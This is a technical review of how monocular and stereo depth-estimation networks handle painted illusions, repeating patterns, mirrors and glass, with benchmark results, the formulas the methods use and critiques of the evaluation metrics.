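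Unknown camera positions may add to the problem. A stereo network relies on the two cameras being side by side and pointing the same way, whereas VGGT has to estimate how the camera moved. Moving the camera 12 cm sideways shifts the whole poster by 40 pixels. Turning it by 2.3 degrees on the spot shifts the centre of the poster by the same amount, and even 300 pixels from the centre the two shifts differ by only about 4 pixels. A pure turn carries no information about depth, so if a network interprets the shift as a turn, any depth fits the two images, including that of the pictured corridor. Objects at other distances in the room rule out a pure turn, but only if they are in view and the network gives them enough weight.

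### MonoTrap: painted holes and false windows

In *Stereo Anywhere*, Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues (2024) introduced MonoTrap, a second, smaller dataset that avoids the doubt about training. Its 26 scenes contain flat patterns that imitate holes in a wall or floor, or transparent surfaces with something visible behind them. The researchers recorded the scenes with a calibrated pair of cameras and measured the true depth with the same model of LiDAR camera that Yao and colleagues used. RAFT-Stereo had been trained only on SceneFlow, which contains no illusions.

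They scored the networks with AbsRel and with a stricter version of delta-1 that accepts a factor of only 1.05.

| Network | AbsRel (%) | Pixels within a factor of 1.05 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 53.46 | 15.21 |
| Depth Anything V2, RANSAC alignment | 27.92 | 19.43 |
| Depth Pro | 47.77 | 21.90 |
| Depth Pro, RANSAC alignment | 20.82 | 22.88 |
| RAFT-Stereo | 5.01 | 77.05 |
| Stereo Anywhere | 3.50 | 80.27 |

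The two rows for each single-image network differ only in how the evaluators fitted the scale and shift. Ordinary least squares uses every pixel, so the painted hole also distorts the rest of the room, which the network may have got right. RANSAC fits a large, consistent group of pixels and ignores the others. This roughly halved the error, so about half of the first figure came from the alignment. Even with RANSAC, only about one pixel in five came within 5% of the true value.

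Bartolomei and colleagues caution that the experiment was not mainly meant to compare single-image and stereo networks. The single-image networks' predictions were aligned to the true depth, which helped them, but the networks had less information. Still, the result supports the one from the larger dataset, since RAFT-Stereo's error was a quarter of the lowest single-image error even though it had never been trained on an illusion.

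Depth Anything V2 did much worse here than on the scenes recorded by Yao and colleagues, where its AbsRel was 0.14, or 14%. The scenes and the alignment differ, and 26 scenes is a small sample, so neither number is a good estimate of how this network would do on posters and murals in general.

### How Stereo Anywhere combines matching with a monocular estimate

Stereo matching needs visible detail to match between two images, and a blank wall or the inside of a plain black painted hole has very little. It also makes errors at mirrors and glass, where monocular networks often do better. Bartolomei and colleagues built Stereo Anywhere to use a monocular network in those places without repeating its mistakes on pictures, and they used MonoTrap mainly to test whether this worked.

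The program begins as RAFT-Stereo does. It turns each image into a grid of features at a quarter of the original resolution and compares every position in the left grid with every position in the same row of the right grid:

V(i, j, k) = Σₕ F_L(h, i, j)·F_R(h, i, k)

Here F_L and F_R are the left and right features, h indexes the features at one position, i is the row, and j and k are the columns in the left and right grids. A high value of V means the two positions look alike, and j − k is the disparity if they show the same point. The table of all values of V is called a cost volume.

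Stereo Anywhere then builds a second cost volume from depth maps instead of photographs. Depth Anything V2 processes the left and right images separately, and the program uses each depth map to work out which way the surface faces at every position. It compares these directions in the same way as the features. A flat wall faces the same way everywhere, so direction alone would leave many possible matches. The program therefore divides the scene into eight depth layers and allows matches only within a layer.

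The second volume supplies a coarse disparity map and a confidence for each pixel. The confidence depends on how sharply the match scores single out one position:

C = 1 − H/log₂ n

In this formula, n is the number of candidate positions. The program converts their scores to probabilities, and H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. The confidence C is 1 if one position has all the probability and 0 if all positions are equally likely. With 256 candidates, C is 0.875 when two positions share the probability equally, so it falls much more when the probability is spread over many positions than when it is split between two. The program gives more weight to confident pixels when it fits the scale and shift that turn Depth Anything V2's relative map into disparities.

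The rescaled monocular map is the first guess. A recurrent network, which applies the same computation repeatedly, then revises it 32 times. At each step, the network looks up both cost volumes near the current disparity and computes a correction. It has to learn how to balance the two sources, since no switch selects between them.

The network did not learn this balance from SceneFlow alone, because matching works well on almost all of those rendered scenes and a network trained on them can leave the monocular branch unused. So the researchers damaged parts of one cost volume or the other during training. Sometimes they shifted the best matches to wrong positions, as a mirror would, and sometimes they added noise or false peaks to imitate blank areas and repeating patterns. They also occasionally replaced the monocular branch's map with the true depth to encourage use of that branch. They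 left Depth Anything V2 unchanged throughout.

On MonoTrap, the combination had a slightly lower error than RAFT-Stereo, 3.50% against 5.01%, but the size of the improvement means little with 26 scenes. It matters more that the monocular map did no visible harm, even though it was badly wrong on these scenes and every estimate started from it.

Bartolomei and colleagues added a hand-written rule for mirrors. Stereo matching places a reflection behind the glass, so the true surface is the nearer of the two candidates. The program weakens matches that lie behind the monocular surface if the monocular map agrees between the two views and puts the surface nearer than the coarse disparity does, or if the coarse disparity is unreliable. With a painted hole, the monocular estimate is too far away and matching gives the nearer, correct surface, so the first condition should not apply.

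A drawing of an object that seems to stand up from the page could cause errors, because the false monocular estimate is nearer than the paper. The rule lowers a match score by at most 10%, so a clear match on the paper might still score highest. The MonoTrap scenes that Bartolomei and colleagues describe do not test this case, because they imitate holes and see-through surfaces.

The extra branch makes Stereo Anywhere slower and increases its memory use. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, it took 0.63 seconds to process a pair of images 1,024 pixels square, compared with 0.36 seconds for RAFT-Stereo, and used more than twice as much memory.

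### Asking a vision-language model where stereo will fail

Yao and colleagues also combined a stereo network with Depth Anything V2, but used a vision-language model to decide which of the two to trust. They give the model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, the photograph and ask it to find any transparent or reflective objects, such as mirrors, glass, windows or showcases, and give the corners of each one. A second network, adapted from the image generator FLUX, uses the model's internal features to draw a mask of these objects. The mask is turned into a map of how far to trust the stereo estimate at each pixel, and a last stage uses that map to combine the two disparity maps.

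The training target for the trust map marked a pixel as reliable if the stereo network's disparity there was close to the true disparity. The language model adds general knowledge that the match scores do not contain, for instance that a framed rectangle above a washbasin is probably a mirror.

The question is about materials and does not mention pictures. When a photograph shows a mural, the correct answer is that nothing in it is reflective, so the method keeps relying on the stereo estimate. It therefore handles flat pictures without recognising them as pictures.

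On the real test scenes, the fusion method had a bad2 of 26.72%, slightly worse than RAFT-Stereo's 24.32%, and about the same AbsRel, 0.03 against 0.04. Its advantage appears on Booster, a dataset of mirrors, glass and other difficult materials. Screens may explain some of the small loss on pictures. If the method treats their glossy surfaces as reflective, it would give more weight to the monocular estimate where a video of a deep scene misleads that estimate. The published averages combine screens and paintings, so they can't show whether this happened.

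*The 3D Mirage* criticises the method for the amount of computation it needs, most of which comes from the language model. Training took almost 20 days on four H100 processors. For a product that has two cameras and mainly needs protection from flat pictures, ordinary stereo matching needs less computation and did no worse in this test.

### Stripes that mislead stereo matching

Two cameras are not a complete safeguard, because matching has a weakness of its own. It assumes that the correct match looks better than any other, and a repeating pattern breaks that assumption. *DepthVanish* (2025), a study of attacks on stereo depth, expresses the problem as

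C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s)

where C is the cost of matching pixel x at disparity d (lower is better), s is the spacing of the pattern in pixels, and n is any whole number. If moving one view by a full repeat makes the pattern line up again, the wrong match costs no more than the right one.

Suppose a fence 3 m away has slats that repeat every 8 pixels. With the example cameras, the correct disparity is 40 pixels, but disparities of 32 and 48 pixels, which correspond to 3.75 m and 2.5 m, fit almost as well. A stereo program that matches the wrong slat puts the fence well behind or in front of its real position, even though the match can look excellent.

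In September 2026, a research team led by Sara Rampazzi showed that repeated patterns could make an obstacle appear closer or farther away than it was. The team tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models and found this weakness in all of them, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In one driving test, a pattern on the back of a vehicle made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The pattern did not have to cover the whole scene.

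Rampazzi stressed that no attacker is necessary, since fences and other regularly spaced objects can have the same effect. It is less clear how often they do. A network can use the edges of a pattern and the area around it to decide between matches, and *DepthVanish* reports that simple repetition within a small patch hardly changed the estimated distance. The Florida team's result shows that a well-chosen small pattern can still have this effect, but not that every striped fence is dangerous.

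The team also developed defences. For conventional algorithms, they added a step that recognises repetition and prevents wrong matches, and they modified the AI models to respond differently to repeating patterns. They tested the changes in simulation and on a real vehicle. Rampazzi argues that this approach removes the cause of the problem, whereas training on more examples of troublesome patterns would leave it in place.

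A monocular estimate could help resolve ambiguous matches on a striped fence or a patterned board, because a single-image network is unlikely to output a deep space from stripes that don't form a scene. Bartolomei and colleagues imitated this situation, among others, when they added false peaks during training. The estimate doesn't help if the repeating pattern is part of a convincing picture, such as a painted colonnade or a long painted railing. Perspective makes the painted columns narrower and closer together towards the pictured distance, so a wrong match fits less well than on a real fence. But where the columns stay evenly spaced, matching may be ambiguous in the same part of the image where the monocular estimate is wrong.

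## Street art seen with and without its surroundings

The tests on paintings, prints and screens mostly used small scenes and did not vary how much of the surroundings a network could see. *Photorealistic Phantom Roads in Real Scenes* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025), later revised and renamed *The 3D Mirage*, varied this using large street paintings. Its opening example is a stretch of road with a deceptive pattern on it. Depth Anything V2 output a flat road when given a photograph of the whole street, but output obstacles when given only the patterned stretch.

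### Four crops of every photograph

Nguyen and colleagues collected 468 photographs of chalk drawings that look solid from one viewpoint, murals in forced perspective, and large advertisements. About 80% of the scenes are outdoors, 40% show pictures on pedestrian walkways, and 8% show billboards or something similar. They outlined every picture by hand. In the 16% of scenes where a picture ran across several surfaces, they outlined the part on each surface separately. In about 40% of scenes, people or real objects stand on or near the picture. Where these fell inside a picture's outline, the researchers drew nested outlines to exclude them, because they really are three-dimensional.

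For each photograph, the researchers generated four random crops centred on the picture, with the picture filling at least 40% of each crop. This gave 1,872 pairs of a full view and a crop. The crops imitate the narrow or partly blocked views common in driving.

A crop can remove the painting's border, the kerb and the horizon together, so the comparison can't show which of them the network needed. Some crops must also cut off part of the picture itself, because the pictures cover 49% of the photograph on average and the crops only 41%. Cropping moves the picture within the frame too, which was enough to change the estimates in the Delft experiments.

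### Scoring false relief without measured depth

Nobody measured the distances in these scenes, so the scores use only the shape of the depth map. Roads and walls are flat or gently curved, and the map should therefore have little curvature inside the outline. For three neighbouring pixels, the second difference is

D(x−1) − 2·D(x) + D(x+1)

where D is the network's output. Values of 1, 2 and 3 give zero, because the slope is constant, while 1, 3 and 2 give −3. The program computes the size of this quantity across and down the map.

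Before doing so, the program cuts the crop's area out of the full-view depth map and resizes it to match the crop. It also rescales both maps so that the values inside the outline, from the 1st to the 99th percentile, fill the same range. This removes the unknown scale and shift of a relative depth map. For each view, the program then sums the largest 10% of the second differences to get t and averages the largest 90% to get m.

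The Deviation Composite Score, DCS, measures false curvature in both views:

DCS = √(T_full² + T_crop²) + (1/N)·Σ √(t_full² + t_crop²)

Here N is the number of pairs, the sum runs over all of them, and T_full and T_crop are the averages of t. The Confusion Composite Score, CCS, measures how much the curvature differs between the views:

CCS = |M_full − M_crop|/√2 + (1/N)·Σ |m_full − m_crop|/√2

M_full and M_crop are the averages of m. Lower is better for both scores.

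DCS doesn't measure how much the surroundings help. Values of 489 for the crop and zero for the full view contribute the same amount to it as 346 for each. CCS compares the two views, but only by their average curvature, so a network that output a pit in the full view and an equally curved mound in the crop would have a CCS of zero.

To check that the scores respond to the illusion, Nguyen and colleagues took four scenes and used an AI image editor to replace the painting with an ordinary surface. They made the same 16 crops of the original and edited images. DCS was about 54 without the illusion and 861 with it. CCS was also higher with the illusion, at 0.00074 compared with 0.00014. Adding noise to the edited photographs raised DCS to 65 at most. The test covered only four scenes, but cropping or resizing would not easily explain a sixteenfold difference in DCS.

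### Which networks output the most false relief

All the networks scored far above the edited scenes. The table lists some of them by DCS, with CCS in thousandths.

| Network | Type of output | DCS | CCS (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | Metric depth | 468 | 1.00 |
| Depth Anything Large | Inverse depth | 495 | 0.60 |
| Depth Pro | Metric depth | 649 | 1.60 |
| MiDaS | Inverse depth | 670 | 0.92 |
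| Depth Anything V2 Large | Inverse depth | 995 | 1.47 |
| Marigold | Relative depth | 1,427 | 4.70 |

Nguyen and colleagues' plots for the Depth Anything family show systematically higher curvature in the crop than in the full view. The two terms of CCS indicate how consistent this difference was, since they would be equal if every pair changed in the same direction. For Depth Anything V2 Large they are 0.68 and 0.78 thousandths, so increases outweighed decreases by about 15 to 1 in total size.

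Some of the increase may come from finer detail rather than missing surroundings. Depth networks usually resize each image to a similar working size, so a painting takes up more pixels in a crop than in the full photograph. Cropping added little relief to ordinary surfaces in the edited scenes, but it could still sharpen false relief already present in the full view.

Results from the versions of Depth Anything V2 trained for metric depth hint at which surroundings matter. The large outdoor version had a CCS of 3.92 thousandths, compared with 2.35 for the large indoor version. When pavements or a road horizon remained visible in the crop, a medium-sized outdoor version sometimes output the correct flat surface. Without them, it could output incoherent noise or fill the painting with a nearly vertical patch, like an object standing in the road. The indoor versions also made mistakes, but their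 false shapes were more similar across the two views. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that varied, cluttered indoor training scenes make a network rely more on local evidence. However, these descriptions come from selected images rather than a test that removed one cue at a time.

### Sharp, noisy and smoothly wrong depth maps

Depth Anything V2 Large has twice the DCS of its predecessor, but DCS also depends on how sharp a false edge is, so illusions don't necessarily fool it twice as often. Suppose both networks output the same false step in a road, from 0 to 1 on the rescaled range. The absolute second differences along a row add up to 2 if the step takes one pixel and 0.2 if it is blurred over ten, so the sharper network scores ten times worse for the same false height.

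Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by looking at examples. The medium-sized networks of both generations did about equally well on easy pictures. On difficult ones, both produced false relief, but the newer network's relief had crisper edges and more detail. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the higher scores at least partly to this sharpness.

Noise also raises DCS. If the values along a row of 1,000 pixels alternate between 1% of the range too high and 1% too low, each second difference is 0.04, and the largest 10% add up to 4. This is twice the sum for the sharp step, although the noise would hardly matter to a car. The control with noisy photographs tested noise in the input, much of which a network may smooth away, so it doesn't rule out an effect from noise in the output. DepthFM, another generative model, scored 2,083. Output noise could partly explain its high score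 and Marigold's, but the published scores don't separate noise from false shapes.

The large outdoor version scored 1,085, better than the medium-sized version's 1,439. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this improvement often hides worse behaviour, because a smooth error can score better. In confusing scenes, the large version tended to fill the picture with a featureless patch that followed neither the painted scene nor the road.

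The rescaling removes the size of an error. On a wall facing the camera squarely, a false ridge 2 cm deep and a false tunnel 2 m deep would get the same score if they had the same shape. A uniform error in distance disappears. DCS would therefore not measure the error that Jiang and colleagues found on flat printed patterns, where metric networks underestimated depth by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.3 but got the shape nearly right.

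Another problem is that the networks output different quantities. Depth Anything V2 outputs disparity, while Ali and colleagues list depth as the output of Depth Pro and Marigold. A flat surface stays flat in disparity but not in depth. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, mounted 1.5 m above a flat road, the points 100, 150 and 200 pixels below the horizon are 15 m, 10 m and 7.5 m away. Their disparities rise in equal steps, but their distances fall by 5 m and then by 2.5 m. A perfect depth map of a flat road is therefore somewhat curved, which puts networks that output depth at a disadvantage unless the evaluators first convert all outputs to disparity.

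DCS is more useful for comparing one network's results with and without an illusion than for ranking different networks. Researchers need a measured reference to find out how often networks are wrong about a picture. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (Karim, Samin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve networks on stereo photographs from the collection by Yao and colleagues, fitting scale and shift only outside each printed sheet, poster or monitor. The median error was larger inside the picture than outside on 33.4% of images. This is a broad definition of being fooled, since even a slightly larger error counted, but most images still did not meet it. The photographs showed the pictures' surroundings, and unlike pavement art, the pictures were not chosen for their power to deceive.

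### Training a network to flatten the picture

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to remove the false relief through training, with a method they call Grounded Self-Distillation. They start with two copies of Depth Anything V2 Large, a frozen teacher and a student. They train the student to predict a flat surface where there is a picture and to match the teacher's output everywhere else.

The student's original weights stay fixed too. Training changes only small adapters attached to the encoder, the part of the network that turns the image into features, along with a small helper network used during training. The adapters use a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which replaces a layer's weight matrix W with

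W + 2·B·A

where B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows. If W has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains 4.2 million numbers, but B and A together contain 81,920. All the adapters together have about 4 million numbers to train. Afterwards, a developer can add the product to W once and for all, so the repaired network is no slower than the original.

During training, the teacher and the student both process the full photograph and a crop. The loss has three main parts:

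- **Curvature inside the picture.** The loss increases with the second differences in the student's depth map, which pushes the student towards a smooth surface.
- **Position of the picture.** A smooth surface could still float a metre above the road. The program therefore takes the teacher's depth in a ring 3 pixels wide around the picture and fits a few candidate planes to it. The helper network weighs the candidates, and the loss pulls the student towards the resulting surface. Using several planes allows for a painting that continues from the pavement up a wall.
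- **Everything outside the picture.** The loss increases if the student's depth or curvature differs from the teacher's. Just outside the outline, the student has to follow a smoothed version of the teacher's map but keep real edges, such as the knee of a man next to a painting.

The total loss weights the crop more heavily than the full photograph. In the original version of the study, one training image in five was an ordinary street photograph, to make the student model less likely to flatten everything. Training took one pass through the data on one A100 processor.

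The ring gives the right position only if the picture is flush with what surrounds it. Karim and colleagues, who fitted a plane to a wider ring in their tests, warn that this method can misplace a panel standing in front of its background. If a poster fills a freestanding sign 5 m away and the ring falls on a building 20 m away, the fitted plane puts the poster on the building. Any error the teacher makes in the ring also carries over to the fitted plane.

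### What the repair changed

The repair reduced DCS from 995 to 59, about the level of the four scenes without an illusion. It also reduced CCS from 1.47 to 0.19 thousandths. Nguyen and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by leaving some out. The table shows the results from the original version of the study, in which the full method reached a DCS of 64. The last column shows the share of point pairs in indoor photographs that the network ordered correctly by distance.

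| Version | DCS | Agreement with the teacher outside pictures | Correct order indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 995 | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whole encoder retrained, no adapters | 29 | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| Adapters, no flattening loss | 971 | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Adapters, no preservation loss | 47 | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| Full method | 64 | 93.9% | 89.7% |

Retraining the whole encoder produced the worst network in the table, even though it had the best DCS. Retraining removed nearly all the curvature from the paintings, but also much of the network's ability to tell which of two points is nearer. Training without the preservation loss also gave a better DCS than the full method, but the flattening spread beyond the paintings and blurred people, cars and buildings.

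The full method failed on a drawing of a large cube that seemed to stick out of the ground, probably because the training images contained few illusions of this kind. It also failed on a photorealistic scene seen from far away.

### Does a lower score mean better depth?

The fall in DCS is weak evidence by itself, because the training loss penalised second differences inside hand-drawn outlines, which are what DCS adds up. Nguyen and colleagues say they did not optimise the scores directly, but they also say that the training objective "mirrors the axes of our evaluation". Even on photographs kept out of training, a low DCS mainly shows that training reduced what the loss penalised.

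The test on the 3D-Visual-Illusion dataset is much better evidence, because it uses measured depth and the student had not trained on any of its images. EPE fell from 5.81 to 1.75 pixels. Two students trained with other weightings of the loss reached 1.89 and 1.90, with a bad2 of about 29%, compared with 61% for the original network. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on one particular weighting, and what the student learned about flat pictures carries over to new ones.

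The single-image network's EPE of 1.75 is close to RAFT-Stereo's 1.62, but evaluators aligned its output, and not RAFT-Stereo's, to the measured depth. The table tops and walls in the test also favour a network that has become biased towards flat surfaces in training. The dataset contains no matching real holes or solid objects, so it doesn't test whether the network can distinguish them from pictures.

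The results for other networks were less convincing. On ZoeDepth, the same training reduced DCS from 589 to 335 and raised delta-1 from 76.2% to 84.8%. On Marigold, it reduced DCS by 44%, from 2,009 to 1,127, but measured depth hardly improved. EPE on the 3D-Visual-Illusion test fell only from 8.37 to 8.02 pixels, and bad2 rose slightly, from 69.0% to 70.6%. Marigold's error on ordinary indoor scenes rose by about 10%. Nguyen and colleagues describe this experiment as a feasibility check.

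Marigold's starting score of 2,009 was well above its 1,427 in the main comparison. For the repair, the researchers ran it with a sampler that generates the depth map in a single step. If the sampler caused the difference, DCS depends considerably on how a network is run as well as on the network itself.

### Potholes, kerbs and speed bumps

A network that learns to flatten patterned road could also flatten a real hazard. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the outlines and the preservation loss protect real relief, but they acknowledge that they did not test the repaired network on potholes, kerbs or speed bumps. The outlines exist only during training, so on the road the network has to rely on whatever distinction it has learned between flat patterns and real relief.

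The student was trained on many examples of real people beside paintings, and of ordinary streets. The 3D-Mirage photographs don't include potholes or kerbs, so training may have done little to teach it how a painted hole differs from a real one.

The benchmarks for ordinary scenes probably wouldn't reveal the damage. Suppose a camera 1.5 m above the road, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, sees the top of a speed bump 100 pixels below the horizon. If the bump is 10 cm high, its top is 1,000 × 1.4/100 = 14 m away. A network that flattened the bump would output 15 m. The two distances differ by a factor of only 1.07, which passes delta-1, and most pairs of points in the image would keep the same order, so the score could stay almost unchanged.

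A model would get a better DCS for flattening the bump if the bump were inside an outline. A direct test would pair real potholes and bumps with convincing paintings of them, and count both the false obstacles and the missed hazards. A false obstacle may make a car brake unnecessarily, while a pothole that the model flattens would not prompt the car to slow down.

Another option is to move the camera without changing the network. Karim and colleagues use a network's depth map to predict how the image should change if the depicted scene is real and how if the surface is flat. They then compare both predictions with a photograph taken from another position. If the available movements cannot distinguish the two possibilities, their program gives no answer. One camera movement reduced the median surface error, pooled over twelve networks, by 31.5%.

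Such a comparison could in principle distinguish a real bump from a painted one, but it needs enough movement. In the example with stereo cameras 12 cm apart, the top of the bump has a disparity of 8.6 pixels, compared with 8 for flat road at the same place in the image. At 5 m the difference grows to about 1.7 pixels and is easier to detect, but a moving car has much less room to react.

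## Mirrors and glass: what the benchmarks measure

A benchmark for mirrors and glass is only as reliable as its method of measuring true depth. A depth camera can measure the distance to a painted wall, but at a mirror it may return a false distance or none at all. If a dataset includes these false distances, a network trained on it can learn the wrong depths, which will then be scored as correct in tests.

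### Wrong distances in the labels

Cameras such as the Kinect send out infrared light and need enough of it to come back from the surface they are measuring. *Mirror3D* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) examined how mirrors had affected three widely used indoor datasets. Mirrors appeared in 96 of the 464 scenes in NYUv2, the source of the 654 photographs on which Ali and colleagues tested Depth Anything V2, and in 79 of the 90 homes in Matterport3D. In ScanNet, they appeared in only 282 of about 1,500 scenes, and Tan and colleagues suspect the people scanning the rooms avoided them.

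They corrected the labels by assuming that mirrors are flat. A classifier sorted the images by how likely they were to contain a mirror, and annotators checked about 30,000 of them and outlined each mirror they found. A program then fitted a plane to the depth readings along the mirror's border, which is usually a frame or wall that depth cameras can measure. An annotator inspected the plane in 3D and adjusted it where necessary. If the plane is aX + bY + cZ + e = 0, the line of sight through pixel (u, v) meets it at

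Z = −e·f/(a·u + b·v + c·f)

and this distance replaces whatever the sensor recorded. Suppose a mirror is 3 m away at the image centre and turned so that it recedes by half a metre for every metre to the right. With f = 1,000 pixels, the corrected depth is 3.33 m at 200 pixels right of centre and 2.73 m at 200 pixels left. The annotators produced 7,011 planes in 5,894 images, which took about 145 hours.

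Tan and colleagues then scored several methods on NYUv2 images with mirrors, against both the original and the corrected labels. The table shows root-mean-square errors over the mirror pixels. BTS estimates depth from the photograph alone, while saic, a depth-completion method, also receives the sensor's readings and fills in the gaps.

| Method | Labels used in training | Error against original labels (m) | Error against corrected labels (m) |
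|---|---|---|---|
| BTS | Original | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| BTS | Corrected | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| saic | Original | 0.10 | 1.17 |
| saic | Corrected | 0.20 | 1.08 |

Depth completion looks nearly perfect when scored against the original labels, with an error of 10 cm, but has the largest error in the table when scored against the corrected ones. The method had largely reproduced the sensor's false readings, which the original labels also contained. Training it on corrected labels hardly helped, presumably because its input still included the false readings. Training BTS on corrected labels halved its error against the corrected labels but slightly increased its error against the original ones.

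The experiment is small, since NYUv2 has only 125 images with annotated mirrors, including those used for training. A third method, VNL, had larger errors after training on corrected labels. But its error was also almost 6 m on ordinary pixels, so something other than the mirrors had probably gone wrong.

Some datasets had already been partly corrected. In Matterport3D, the raw sensor depth was off by 2.6 m on mirrors, but the depth from the finished 3D models was off by only 0.63 m. Tan and colleagues think this is because people had marked some reflective surfaces when the models were built. The accuracy of a depth label at a mirror can therefore depend on an undocumented step in making the dataset.

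### Coating the glass

Fitting a plane works for a flat mirror with a measurable border, but not for a bottle or a glass bowl. According to *SeeGroup* (Wen and Deng, 2026), researchers building real-world benchmarks of transparent objects usually photograph each object, paint it with a matt coating and measure the painted version with ordinary sensors.

The best-known benchmark of this kind is *Booster* (2023). It has 606 samples from 85 indoor scenes, with 12-megapixel photographs and a true depth for nearly every pixel. Its makers coated the mirrors and glass and projected light patterns onto the scene, so that a pair of cameras had plenty of detail to match. The coating is too thin to affect the depths noticeably, but it means that the correct depth for a window is always the distance to the pane, not to the garden behind it.

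### The challenges on Booster images

Since 2023, researchers have run public contests on specular and transparent surfaces at NTIRE, a workshop on image restoration, and later at TRICKY, a workshop on transparent and reflective objects. NTIRE listed the contest again for 2026, with a stereo track. Few registrants finish. *NTIRE 2024 Challenge on HR Depth* (Ramirez, Lan and colleagues, 2024) reports about 120 registrations and eight final teams for single images. *TRICKY 2025 Challenge on Monocular Depth* (Ramirez, 2025) reports 50 registrations and two teams that submitted full reports.

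*NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth* (Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues, 2025) scored transparent and mirror surfaces separately from everything else. The single-image track used 159 test photographs from 18 scenes. Before scoring, the organisers aligned each predicted depth map to the true depth using one scale and one shift per image. The main measure was the share of pixels whose predicted depth was within a factor of 1.05 of the true depth. The contest had 177 registrations and four final entries in each track.

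| Entry | Transparent and mirror pixels within 1.05 (%) | Other pixels within 1.05 (%) | Transparent and mirror pixels within 1.25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavreniuk (winner) | 87.67 | 82.13 | 99.84 |
| colab | 86.64 | 80.22 | 99.83 |
| PreRdw | 84.58 | 79.10 | 99.86 |
| IPCV | 62.66 | 62.70 | 99.19 |
| ZoeDepth (baseline) | 45.21 | 60.23 | 93.06 |

Every entry beat ZoeDepth, a network from 2023, on both kinds of surface. The winner was more accurate on glass and mirrors than on the rest of the image. A mirror or an oven door is one smooth surface, while the rest of the image includes clutter and object edges, where a 5% error is easy to make. Teams could train on 228 Booster image pairs of similar scenes, so the scores don't show how well the entries would do on unfamiliar kinds of glass.

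Zama Ramirez and colleagues nevertheless observed that the entries still struggled with mirrors and water surfaces. On the looser measure, the winner scored 99.84% within a factor of 1.25, which suggests that it did not give whole mirrors the depth of their reflections. In the earlier example of glass 3 m away and a reflected lamp at 5 m, a network that output the lamp's distance would be off by a factor of 1.67. If the winner had done this across a whole mirror in even one of the 18 scenes, its score would probably have been several points lower. Most of its errors were between 5% and 15%, which would make a mirror look bent or tilted but would not place it as far away as the reflected room.

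The published combined score can still hide differences between materials. If a bottle stands 10 cm in front of a wall and 1 m from the camera, a network that misses the bottle and outputs the wall's depth is off by only a factor of 1.1. Missing a mirror often causes a much larger error.

In the stereo track, SRC-B had the best result on glass and mirrors. Its estimates were off by more than 2 pixels at 42.47% of the pixels there, compared with 22.54% elsewhere. Weouibaguette had the best result over the whole image but did worse on glass and mirrors, where 52.30% of its estimates were off by more than 2 pixels and its average error was four times as large as SRC-B's.

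### Why a second camera does not help

On flat pictures, RAFT-Stereo made far smaller errors than the single-image networks. Yao and colleagues ran many of the same networks on Booster, using its training images at a quarter of the original resolution. Their table separates what they call transparent regions from the rest. The figures for Depth Pro were calculated after alignment.

| Network | Bad2, other regions (%) | Bad2, transparent regions (%) | EPE, other regions (pixels) | EPE, transparent regions (pixels) |
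|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 47.25 | 77.98 | 2.91 | 7.19 |
| Depth Pro | 53.25 | 64.25 | 3.96 | 6.02 |
| VGGT | 32.27 | 72.22 | 3.32 | 10.78 |
| RAFT-Stereo | 13.10 | 67.84 | 3.13 | 9.55 |
| Yao and colleagues' fusion | 10.06 | 56.77 | 1.76 | 7.32 |

RAFT-Stereo's bad2 was five times as high on transparent regions as elsewhere, and it lost almost all of its advantage there. Depth Pro, which uses one camera, had a lower bad2 and a lower average error on those regions, although aligning its predictions to the true depth helped it.

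Stereo matching fails at a mirror because both cameras record the reflection at the position of its virtual image. Clean glass causes a similar error without any reflection. If a window is 2 m away and a wall is 4 m behind it, the example cameras (f = 1,000 pixels, 12 cm apart) give a disparity of 60 pixels for the window and 20 for the wall. The pane may have no visible marks to match at 60 pixels, while the wall's texture matches almost perfectly at 20, so the program outputs 6 m. The matching score does not indicate the error, because the match is correct for the wall.

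These results look much worse than the contest's, but the tolerances differ. At 1 m from the example cameras, the 2-pixel limit allows an error of about 1.7%, while the contest allowed 5%. Most of the networks Yao and colleagues tested had also not been trained on Booster.

### When one pixel shows two surfaces

A camera pointed at a window receives light from both the pane and the wall behind it, so either distance could count as correct. Zama Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity but argue that missing the glass should still count as a failure in applications such as picking up glassware or navigating a building with glass doors. A robot reaching for an item in a clear plastic box needs both distances, one to avoid hitting the box and one to find the item.

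Wen and Deng use a definition of depth that allows several answers, with a new layer starting at every change of material along a line of sight. If a pane 6 mm thick is 2 m away and the wall is at 6 m, the layers are at 2 m, 2.006 m and 6 m. The second layer, the back of the pane, is at almost the same depth as the first, so the benchmark they use, LayeredDepth, reports separate scores for only the first, third and fifth layers. By this definition a mirror has no layer at the virtual image, because there is no surface there, so a network that predicts the depth of the reflected room is wrong even if it is allowed to give several depths.

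The obvious way to output layers is to put the nearest surface at each pixel in the first map, the next in the second, and so on. This works for a single window. But if two panes partly overlap, the first map contains all of the front pane and the uncovered part of the rear one, with a jump between them, and the rear pane ends up split between maps. *SeeGroup* instead lets the network decide which surfaces to group together. For each pixel, it predicts several candidate depths dᵢ, each with a width bᵢ for its uncertainty, and combines them into one curve over depth x:

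Λ(x) = maxᵢ (1/(2bᵢ))·exp(−|x − dᵢ|/bᵢ)

The main part of the loss is −Σ log Λ(zₖ), summed over the true depths zₖ at that pixel. It is low when every true depth lies near a peak of the curve, and it doesn't depend on which candidate produced which peak. A second term penalises candidates that are far from every true depth. At test time, the peaks are the predicted layers.

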